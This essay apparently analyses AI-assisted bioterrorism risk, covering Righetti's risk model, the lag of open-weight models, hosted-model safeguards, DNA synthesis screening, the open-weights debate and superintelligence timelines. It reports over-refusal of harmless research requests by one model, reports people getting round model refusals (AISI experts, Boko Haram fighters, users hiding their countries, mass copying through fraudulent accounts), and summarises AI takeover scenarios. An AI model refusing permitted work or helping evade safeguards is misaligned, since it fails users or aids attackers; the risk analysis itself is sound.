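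The difference arises because Righetti runs a simulation instead of multiplying single numbers. He draws each input at random from a range, repeats this 100,000 times, and reports the median result. Many of the ranges are skewed, with a long tail of high values. For an epidemic's death toll, the range is 100,000 to 10 million. On the skewed (lognormal) curve he uses, the median is one million and the average is about 2.7 million, which is close to his 2.5 million. Multiplying 0.15% by the median gives 1,500, which is much closer to his 2,000.

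Decisions should be based on the average risk rather than the median. If someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.2% or 1.5%, the median is 0.2%, but the probability they should act on is 0.6%. If Righetti's results are also roughly lognormal, the average annual risk is about 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it. Average deaths would be about 8,000 a year without AI and 58,000 with it, so the figures he calls expected deaths would be about a quarter of the true expectation under his assumptions.

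That affects whether AI reaches OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Using the medians, AI adds 12,000 deaths a year. Righetti follows the US government in valuing a life at $8.75 million, so the harm comes to about $105 billion, just over the $100 billion threshold. Using the averages, AI adds about 50,000 deaths a year, and the harm is more than four times the threshold.

Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk was lower than the model's, rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The specialists' estimate of the risk rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%, mainly because they expected AI to give 350,000 people the necessary ability instead of 981,000. All the reviewers had read Righetti's draft before answering, so the similarity of their estimates to his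 only weakly confirms them. Some reviewers disagreed so strongly about individual inputs that their 90% ranges didn't overlap.

Righetti also considers an AI that can identify or design a virus likely to spread. Such an AI raises the published annual risk only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but nearly quadruples the estimated deaths, to 52,000 a year, because he assumes such a virus would be deadlier.

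### Where the extra risk comes from

Biology PhDs are less than 0.1% of the people in the model, but in the hand calculation they account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI and about a fifth with it. Science graduates account for two-thirds of the increase in risk, other people for a fifth, and PhDs for the remaining eighth.

Only part of the increase comes from skill. Nearly half comes from Righetti's assumption that people without a biology PhD become twice as willing to try once AI has made success more likely. Without the doubling, the AI-assisted risk is 0.69%. The assumption is plausible, since a project with a 20% chance of success in three months is more tempting than one with a 1% chance in a year, but no experiment supports the factor of two.

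The next table repeats the hand calculation with different assumptions about who would try.

| Assumption | Annual risk without AI | Annual risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's rates | 0.16% | 1.14% |
| Everyone is ten times less willing | 0.016% | 0.11% |
| Everyone is ten times more willing | 1.6% | 11% |
| AI makes nobody more willing | 0.16% | 0.69% |
| Only PhDs are ten times less willing | 0.05% | 0.92% |
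| One in a billion tries, except among PhDs | 0.12% | 0.28% |

If AI had this ability for three years before superintelligence, the chance of an epidemic in that time would be about 0.3% with the rate ten times lower and nearly 30% with the rate ten times higher. Two people could therefore agree on everything about AI and laboratory skill, even if one expects no such epidemic and the other thinks one is quite likely.

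High skill and high willingness to try also multiply each other's effect. When Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10%, estimated deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. They stayed below 33,000 when Righetti raised only willingness, to one person per million trying, but exceeded 100,000 with both changes.

### Which rate is most plausible

Righetti assumes that PhDs are ten times as willing to attempt an attack as science graduates, because they are more aware that one is possible and more likely to succeed. He also points to Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher. Amodei expects the opposite, because he thinks people with this much training rarely want to kill strangers. If PhDs are no more willing than science graduates are today, the present risk is only a third of Righetti's estimate, but AI multiplies it by 17 instead of seven.

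Airline pilots are a useful comparison, because they already have the means to kill many people. Righetti counts six murder-suicides by commercial pilots from 1970 to 2024, or about one a year for every three million pilots. He thinks epidemic terrorism is at least ten times rarer, because it takes months of work. Yet the rate he uses for biology PhDs, 0.3 per million, is almost the same as the pilots' rate.

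His rates for the other groups may be too high as well. If they applied to everyone in the three groups, including people unable to succeed, there would be about 2.6 serious attempts a year to make an epidemic virus, or nearly 80 in 30 years. The database lists 13 attempts by individuals to get any biological agent other than a toxin over about the same length of time. Righetti applies the rates only to people able to succeed, who may be more willing to try than the rest, so the comparison isn't quite fair to him. The public record could also miss most attempts, as some specialists believe it does for ricin.

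An appendix to his report estimates that far fewer people, about one in a billion, would seriously pursue epidemic terrorism in a given year (90% range: one in 50 million to one in five billion). For science graduates, the model uses a rate 30 times as high, one in 33 million.

Part of the gap may be an arithmetic error. Righetti estimates how many people would try from the number of plots to assassinate American presidents, of which there have been 32 since the Second World War. The correct figure, given in the appendix, is one plot per 400 million adults per year, but the main text gives 32 per 400 million. If the model uses the appendix's rate for everyone except PhDs, AI adds only about 0.16 percentage points to the annual risk, and three-quarters of that comes from PhDs. Safeguards against novices would then prevent much less harm than the published model suggests.

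Other evidence favours a higher rate. The median specialist in the Forecasting Research Institute survey thought that one in ten million people without expertise would spend at least a month on such a project in 2026, about three times Righetti's rate for science graduates. The superforecasters who reviewed his model also preferred a rate about three times his. He gives the survey little weight because some answers were implausibly high, including two that implied a rate of one person in a thousand.

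Willingness can also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. An average over the past 50 years could therefore be badly wrong for the next three years. Righetti doubts that more research will narrow the range of estimates much, though he thinks government agencies with private information could do better than outsiders.

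## How long dangerous models can be kept from attackers

Righetti's higher estimates assume that people who want to attack can use a sufficiently capable AI model. That may not be true until months or years after a company builds one. An attacker could get past the safeguards on a company's hosted model, steal its weights, or wait for an equally capable open-weight model. The delay lasts until one of these works, so its length depends partly on the attacker. A skilled group might get useful answers from a hosted model soon after its release, while someone working alone who gives up after a few refusals would have to wait for an open-weight one.

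### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Dickson both assumed that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by about a year. In August 2026, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the lag was about six months and had been for several years. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, has measured shorter lags. Its *Open-weight models* gives an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

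CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it lagged American models by eight months. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI also used other tests, some of them not public, and V4 Pro did worse on several of these. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so eight months is probably the more accurate figure for unfamiliar work.

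Epoch AI's method also favours open models. According to Turner's *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, it counts an open model as caught up if that model beats the older closed model in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so the true gap is probably wider than four months.

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier has been measured most often for hacking, compared with other dangerous skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. By mid-2026 it had narrowed to four to seven months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In the latest measurement, published in October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind.

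AISI warns against applying its results to other skills, and nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* mentions a lag of around four months, but that figure appears not to be specific to biology. SecureBio now has an index of biological capability, built with Epoch AI's method, that could be used to measure the lag in biology.

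The indirect evidence is mixed. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older, on two tests of natural science. DeepSeek scored 74% on one and 90% on the other, against 72% and 91% for Opus. On a hacking test, DeepSeek scored 32% and Opus 46%. The lag may therefore be shorter for scientific knowledge than for tasks a model carries out on its own. However, the science tests also cover physics and chemistry, and neither involves guiding a beginner for months. For biological design tools, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that an open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3 appeared six months after the original.

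The lag may be longer in biology. American officials say that Chinese developers have copied abilities from American models by collecting their answers on a large scale. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, according to the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026). If closed models refuse dangerous questions about biology, copying their answers will transfer less dangerous biological knowledge than, say, programming skill.

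### From a lag to a date

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model SecureBio found to outscore every specialist who took the Virology Capabilities Test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. Epoch AI gives Gemini's release date as 19 February 2026. Adding each lag to that date shows when an open-weight model should have reached the same level.

The last column does the same for September 2026, when Anthropic judged that its best model could help novices make a known weapon.

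| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Open model outscores every specialist | Open model can help novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI, general index | June 2026 | January 2027 |
| 6–7 months | Epoch AI, hacking | August–September 2026 | March–April 2027 |
| 8 months | CAISI, five fields | October 2026 | May 2027 |
| 12 months | Kokotajlo and Dickson | February 2027 | September 2027 |

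Anyone can probably already download a model that answers practical virology questions better than the specialists, unless the lag is close to a year. The dates in the last column depend on Anthropic's judgement being right. They could also be somewhat late, because an earlier model may have passed the threshold before Anthropic was ready to say so.

Lengthening the lag removes a larger share of the total risk if superintelligence arrives sooner. Suppose the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.16% until attackers have access and 1.14% afterwards, as in the hand calculation from Righetti's model, and that safeguards on closed models work perfectly until then. If superintelligence arrives three years after the closed model, the total risk is about 3.1% with a four-month lag and 2.4% with a twelve-month lag. If it arrives after one year, the figures are 0.8% and 0.16%. The extra eight months therefore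 remove about a fifth of the risk over three years and four-fifths over one year.

The largest open models need expensive hardware, which may make them awkward for a lone attacker to use. This probably doesn't add much delay, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched what the leading models could do a year or less before.

### One model, two versions

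A company that runs a model on its own servers can control how people use it at several points. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and use separate programs, called classifiers, to block requests and answers that look dangerous. Staff can watch for suspicious patterns, ban users, fix weaknesses as they find them and withdraw the model.

A company can also decide who gets which version of a model. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI similarly limits GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, to vetted users.

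Restricted access lets a company block more public requests without depriving scientists of help. It is most effective against unknown individuals with no institution behind them. It is less effective against a disgruntled virologist at a respectable laboratory, the kind of attacker many specialists fear most, because the laboratory may well pass the company's checks.

Strict safeguards also get in the way of ordinary science. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). More refusals don't always mean more safety. Turner describes RefusalBench, a comparison of 19 models in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of harmless research requests, up from 33% for the previous version, without refusing any more of the worrying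 ones. The company behind RefusalBench sells AI tools for biology, so it has an interest in fewer refusals, but its prompts sensibly held the task constant and varied only the risk.

Experts can still override these safeguards, and AISI found ways to do so in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to override them for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. An attacker would also have to keep getting answers for weeks or months, and every session gives the company another chance to notice. These safeguards probably stop most novices and slow down experts.

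When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 with the external filters turned off, the model usually refused to give practical details but would still discuss research strategy, and some refusals contained part of the answer. SecureBio concluded that the model would probably give novices limited help but might still benefit experienced people.

There is also some evidence from actual terrorists. The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted nearly 60 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. According to *Five Things*, they said that fighters had used chatbots to plan attacks and design weapons, and had found the restrictions manageable throughout 2024. The weapons were conventional, for which safeguards are generally weaker than for biology, and the models predated the recent improvements. Juelich thought the group was probably not pursuing weapons of mass destruction.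 Still, the interviews show that an organised group will put effort into getting round refusals.

Attackers can also choose among companies. SecureBio put 542 biology questions written by experts to 52 models from ten developers. The strictest model refused almost all the dangerous questions and the most permissive refused fewer than 10%, though many of the permissive models were old or small. During the three months of testing, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter, while GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 became more permissive. A forecaster who relies on today's safeguards therefore assumes that several competing companies will maintain them.

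### Leaving the knowledge out

Most of these controls disappear when a developer publishes the weights, and refusal training is often easy to reverse. Even before any tampering, no open-weight model in SecureBio's test refused as many as half of the dangerous questions.

Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous material at all. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, removed text about biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an introduction for policymakers, summarises the results. The filtered models did little better than guessing on tests of dangerous knowledge and kept their general abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. After further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material,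 the filtered models still scored well below unfiltered ones.

That is far better than refusal training, which someone can undo without teaching the model anything new. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies, and no defence in the study withstood every combination of attacks. The models tested were also much smaller than the leading open ones, and a larger model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology, which developers can't remove without making the model useless to scientists.

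In July 2026, Anthropic and the company AE Studio introduced a method that would let a developer decide after training whether a model keeps its knowledge of chosen subjects, including virology. The method directs that knowledge into separate parts of the model, which the developer can then remove. A company could keep the full version for vetted users and publish one without virology. *Five Things* reports that the method restricted the knowledge about as well as filtering the training data did, and that the knowledge was harder to restore than after an existing method of making models "unlearn" it.

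Researchers know less about whether filtering works for open biological design tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that some developers filter their data. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Wei and colleagues (2025) built a test of such safeguards because it was unclear whether they would stop a determined person from retraining the model. GovAI adds that language-model agents may help people remove these safeguards.

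OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight language models it released in August 2025. By April 2026, the larger one was well behind the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, scoring 141 to its 152 on Epoch AI's index. It is much less clear whether the Chinese developers of the strongest open models filter their data. Filtering delays attackers only if every developer of a leading open model does it, because an attacker can download whichever model has the knowledge.

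### Checking DNA orders

In synthesis screening, DNA suppliers check what a customer has ordered and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works no matter which model an attacker has used, so it is one of the few measures that remain useful after someone publishes a dangerous model. The experts in the 2025 survey thought mandatory screening and safeguards on models would together remove most of the risk added by AI.

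American rules have so far affected gene synthesis suppliers mainly through requirements on their customers. A 2024 federal framework applies to purchases made with federal research money. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a May 2025 executive order directed the White House science office to add enforcement to the framework and called for a strategy to cover everyone else. A privately funded buyer could still use a supplier that doesn't screen.

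Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, tried to close this gap with the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the act, suppliers would also face audits, and fines of up to $750,000 for companies and $500,000 for individuals. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* called the act the first serious bipartisan legislation to make screening mandatory.

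The senators introduced the bill on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It apparently hadn't become law by July, when the Institute for Progress, a think tank, was still campaigning for a legal requirement with the support of the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed mandatory screening in its Biotech Act, which will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states approve it. The surveyed experts' favourable estimate won't apply until suppliers are legally required to screen.

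### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that people own a model only if they can download it. They can then run it without sending private data to anyone, adapt it, and rely on it because no company can change or withdraw it. AISI accepts these benefits and adds that some AI safety research requires access to weights. Open models are also cheap. AISI ran the same simulated cyberattack for about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

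Opponents of a ban on open models also say that criminals would get the models anyway, while law-abiding people would lose tools they could use to protect themselves. This argument is good when the threat is hacking, because a defender can use the same model to find and fix a weakness before an attacker exploits it. It is weaker for biology, because defenders can't patch the human immune system as they would software.

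People who want restrictions reply that publication is irreversible, but few organisations publicly call for a complete ban. Anthropic, which didn't sign the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, said it supported open models that lack dangerous capabilities. Judging by Anthropic's assessment of its own best model, the strongest open models may soon fail that condition. The Centre for Future Generations also seeks a middle course between fully open and fully closed release.

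In Washington the argument has mostly been about China. In September 2026 a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Their chairmen compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap to adopt but cost billions of dollars to remove.

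They also reject the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind, especially in hacking. They cite an American developer's September finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. This fits independent measurements that put the lag in hacking at four to seven months. A joint British and American test in July was more reassuring, finding another Chinese model, Kimi K3, significantly below the newest closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

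The committees' 12 recommendations include building an American open-weight alternative and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. These measures address dependence and espionage, but they would do little to keep a model from a terrorist, who could still download it. An American alternative could increase the risk if its developers didn't remove dangerous biological knowledge before releasing it.

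In its report, the House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to copying from American models, and it wants to punish the copying. If the committee is right and the penalties work, attackers would have to wait longer for dangerous models. The committee also says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which could lengthen the wait much more. An American ban on open weights would hardly affect the wait while Chinese companies kept publishing the strongest open models.

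## How long the period before superintelligence lasts and what ends it

If a terrorist gets a suitable open-weight model in mid-2027 and superintelligence arrives at the end of that year, the terrorist has about six months to use the model before far more capable systems exist. If superintelligence arrives in mid-2040 instead, the terrorist has thirteen years. Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of superintelligence cover that whole range.

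### Dates that moved out and came back

The AI Futures Project set *AI 2027* in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median date for AGI when the team started writing. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028. Lifland's was 2031, and later that year he pushed it back to 2033 and then 2035. The project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects press reports that the team had been confident an AGI milestone would arrive in 2027.

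The dates then moved earlier again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Kokotajlo made his median for an "automated coder" more than a year earlier. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The November forecasts use a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

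| Forecast made | Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median 2031 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
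| November 2026 | All the update's authors | AGI | 35–65% before 2028 |

AGI here means AI that matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work, which is short of superintelligence. The team expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be quick, because AIs would be doing the research to build their own successors.

The November change came mostly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and its guess that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

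They then projected the trend in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by about September 2027. Extrapolating staff's own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity gives mid-2028, and the team's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. METR also wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times. The team published quickly and said its modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

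Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks the team has gone a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He advises equally against plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if superintelligence takes longer.

Other forecasters have given much later dates. In spring 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel gave a range of 2028 to 2050 for superintelligence, with a median of 2039. Sentinel assumed no deliberate slowdown and no catastrophe, but a severe pandemic might delay superintelligence and so lengthen the interval. By November, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), Sentinel had brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028.

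The latest date for AGI is 2050, the experts' median in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, which reports forecasts from a standing panel of both groups. The experts forecast when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the date includes the time needed to convince them. To count as AGI, a system must also be on sale and outdo a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

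### Adding up the annual risk

The table applies 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the annual risk and *n* is the number of years from the end of 2026, to two medians from the 2025 expert survey. The median annual risk is 1.5% if AI matches virologists at troubleshooting, and 0.4% if AI helps non-experts make a virus but model safeguards and DNA screening are in place.

| Superintelligence arrives at the end of | Years | Total risk at 0.4% a year | Total risk at 1.5% a year |
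|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 2029 | 3 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| 2040 | 14 | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| 2050 | 24 | 9.2% | 30.4% |

The total risk over fourteen years with the safeguards is slightly higher than over three years without them. At either annual rate, the total risk is more than four times as high if superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2029.

Someone unsure when superintelligence will arrive should average the risk of catastrophe across the possible dates, weighted by their probability. If it is equally likely to arrive in one year or in fourteen, and the annual risk is 1.5%, the total risk is about 10.3%. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the fourteen-year case. So even someone who thinks superintelligence is probably close should direct most of their pandemic preparation at the possibility that it is far off.

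The real rate won't stay constant. It would rise as open models improved and more people learned what the models could do, and fall if governments and companies adopted protections. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) covers a RAND report that lists nine kinds of protection and describes the risk as manageable with appropriate safeguards. If the rate is 1.5% a year for three years and protections then reduce it to 0.4% for the next eleven, the total risk is 8.6%. If it starts at 0.4% and rises to 1.5% after three years, the total is 16.3%.

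A constant 1.5% is probably too high for the next year or so, because most attackers would first have to get an open model or get past a company's safeguards, and then do months of laboratory work. Over fourteen years it could easily be too low, because AI that can design new pathogens would be more dangerous than AI that only troubleshoots experiments. Unless defences improve, the table may therefore understate how much the length of the period matters.

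### Would a slowdown mean more exposure?

Kaelber says Anthropic added to the debate over slowing AI when it disclosed that users had hidden their countries while asking for help with pathogens. Dickson accepts that a slowdown could make AI companies less likely to lose control of their systems, but he thinks it could greatly increase the risk from less advanced AI, including AI-assisted biological weapons, because people would have "longer to wait for the superintelligent AI policeman to arrive".

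The added risk of biological catastrophe depends on how long superintelligence is delayed. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only four months later in the slowdown ending than in the race ending. If the risk is 1.5% a year, those months add about half a percentage point, while a ten-year delay would add about 14.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on which abilities it comes early enough to postpone. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that its best model could help novices make a known weapon. Slowing the leading companies now wouldn't undo that, and open models could reach the same level while the leaders waited. In the same assessment, Anthropic judged that AI could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon. A slowdown would postpone that ability for everyone, including attackers. The world would therefore face a longer period of risk from novices with AI help,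 but would have more time to prepare for AI-designed pathogens.

The most detailed proposal for a long delay is *Plan A*, the main scenario of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo, Greenblatt, Lifland and three colleagues published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, but they don't expect governments to carry it out. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project staff say superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

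Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, describes its controls in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the two governments find an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep training and selling models, but only in those centres and below a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause AI progress at about the level of the greatest human experts and spend years working on alignment, or making AI reliably do what people intend.

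Plan A reduces biological risk by limiting where people can use the new technology. Someone could use the methods behind a cancer cure to make a biological weapon or mirror life, so the governments confine AI-assisted economic growth to special zones that all parties monitor heavily. People everywhere can use the models, but the weights stay in guarded data centres. Guards search anyone entering or leaving, and the network connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. This would make a new model much harder for an attacker to obtain than under today's mix of open and closed releases.

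Models that developers have already published are a harder problem. If Anthropic's judgement is right and the recent lag of open models holds, then sometime in 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that helps novices, about two years before the deal. Finding 98.5% of chips protects well against a government that wants to train a superintelligence in secret, but much less well against a small group that needs only enough hardware to run one downloaded model.

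Plan A also makes all AI research public so that countries can check on one another. A commenter on the launch post objected that outsiders might use newly published techniques to make old open-weight models dangerous. The plan reduces this risk by steering progress towards larger training runs, which outsiders couldn't copy without the chips. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains that American and Chinese regulators would also coordinate to ban exceptionally dangerous lines of research. But regulators would have to recognise a dangerous technique before researchers published it, and many people would have legitimate uses for one that made small models much better.

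Alexander acknowledges the trade-off Dickson describes, though he says it was left out of the main text. As work on alignment continues, the risk from AI falls while the accumulated risk from engineered pandemics, mirror life and nuclear war rises, until further delay does more harm than good. He thinks this point comes after decades, not centuries. For the next five years, he is much less worried about those other dangers than about AI.

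In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt estimates that open models would cause 100,000 expected extra deaths a year. At that rate, ten more years before superintelligence would mean a million deaths. He puts the expected toll from AI takeover and related causes at 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. By this rough calculation, a ten-year delay saves lives on balance if it reduces that toll by more than about 0.06%.

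The calculation changes greatly for someone who thinks AI takeover is nearly impossible. If its expected toll were 0.01% of humanity, or 800,000 people, even eliminating the risk wouldn't offset a million deaths from bioterrorism. So the case for a long slowdown depends much more on the risk of takeover than on the precise annual risk of an epidemic.

### The argument for hurrying

Contrary to Plan A, some people who accept that superintelligence is dangerous would still build it quickly, because they think that without its protection somebody will eventually release a pathogen that kills everyone. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a LessWrong essay, replies to this argument.

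The essay accepts that an aligned superintelligence could stop such a pathogen, but sees danger in the period before one exists. People can get around AI models' refusals, and even if one company made a perfectly safe model, a competitor probably wouldn't. The essay treats these problems as minor compared with a fatal one, which is that AI speeds up science as a whole. Today, even a brilliant and malicious scientist couldn't make a pathogen that killed everyone, because nobody knows enough biology. If AI produces a century of progress in ten years, somebody may know enough by 2036, even if every AI system has refused to help with weapons. The essay doubts that anyone could advance biology while leaving out the dangerous parts.

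In the author's view, the biological danger lasts from the time AI can accelerate research until a superintelligence controls everything. Making that period very short would minimise the risk of an engineered plague, but it would also leave people little time to solve alignment, which makes AI takeover more likely. People who consider takeover unlikely tend to expect slow progress towards superintelligence, which would prolong the biological danger.

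The essay shows that hurrying raises the risk of losing control of AI. It doesn't quite refute the case for hurrying, because someone who believes the window has already opened could agree with the whole argument and still want to get through quickly.

The essay also exposes the cumulative-risk formula's assumption that danger accumulates with each calendar year. This is reasonable for terrorists using a downloaded model, since each year brings new people who might try, but less reasonable for dangers that depend on scientific knowledge. If each advance in biology carries some risk, making a century of advances in ten years brings the same total risk sooner. The author concedes that the total might not be higher, but points out that governments would have far less time to respond.

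Readers raised several objections. One argued that AI would also accelerate the management of research, citing the head start that the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders. Another expected defenders to win in cybersecurity but not necessarily in biology, where they might have to protect whole ecosystems as well as people. A third thought the choice between accelerating and slowing was too simple, because developers could steer AI towards detecting outbreaks and monitoring for dangerous work, which they expected to gain some time, though probably not an unlimited amount.

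The commenter who was pessimistic about biology also objected that such arguments rely on a standard that nobody applies outside AI. The commenter guessed that the internet at least quadrupled the risk of someone deliberately engineering a dangerous pathogen, yet hardly anyone would have shut it down in 1995 for that reason. The comparison is partly fair, but quadrupling a tiny risk can be acceptable when quadrupling a larger one isn't, so the answer still depends on the size of the annual risk.

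### Whether superintelligence would end the danger

Dickson's "policeman" and the case for hurrying both rest on the assumption that superintelligence ends the danger from human attackers. Kokotajlo made the most specific case for this in his exchange with Dickson. He argued that by 2028 in *AI 2027*, companies and the military are using superintelligent systems everywhere. Those systems would probably discover a terrorist group building a weapon with an open model, particularly once they had the data and infrastructure of the American intelligence agencies. If a group released mirror life anyway, the systems would have a way to stop it or, failing that, to keep people safe while the biosphere was wrecked. He said he wasn't confident in any of this.

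The argument assumes that the systems have the goal of protecting people, which is true in the slowdown ending but not in the race ending. In the race ending they might still stop terrorists, because a pandemic in 2028 would disrupt the economy they were using to build factories and robots, but two years later they kill nearly everyone themselves. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that companies were not on track to align even a superhuman AI researcher. If that is right, an early superintelligence might replace the danger of human misuse with a greater danger from the AI itself.

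Finding attackers also requires information about them. A small group that runs a downloaded model on its own computer gives AI companies nothing to monitor, so investigators would have to rely on purchases, messages, travel and DNA orders. Great intelligence helps interpret these records, but it can't supply records that nobody kept. Suppose ten million people a year do something that could be part of preparing an attack, such as buying laboratory equipment, and three of them are planning one. A system that wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would produce about 10,000 false alarms a year.

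Better systems could make fewer mistakes with more data, but collecting it means watching more people more closely. The LessWrong essay treats this as a dilemma. If humans remain free to do advanced biology, some can misuse it, and preventing that completely would take nearly total control. Plan A proposes a compromise in which aligned AIs could veto a few catastrophic decisions while human leaders, in China as well as the United States, keep control of ordinary policy. Alexander's example is an AI that refuses to launch nuclear missiles during a coup. A veto would work better for missiles, which governments keep in known places, than for pathogens, which someone could make in any suitable laboratory.

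In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander expects AI to become superhuman before human-level AI has finished spreading through society. On that view, many hospitals and police forces would still be using older systems, or none, when the first superintelligence appeared. Surveillance software could spread quickly wherever the data already existed, but physical defences such as Buterin's air filters would take longer. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI helps attackers faster than defenders because AI models' skill may improve at the pace of computing while physical infrastructure doesn't.

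A group that started work ten months before superintelligence arrived might release its pathogen a week afterwards, when hardly any of the new defences were in place. RAND has studied how governments would cope with something similar. For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other specialists, who had to respond to a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The exercises were part of a series about the period just after AGI arrives. The designers evidently didn't assume that AGI would prevent such a pandemic, though the exercises don't show that one is likely.

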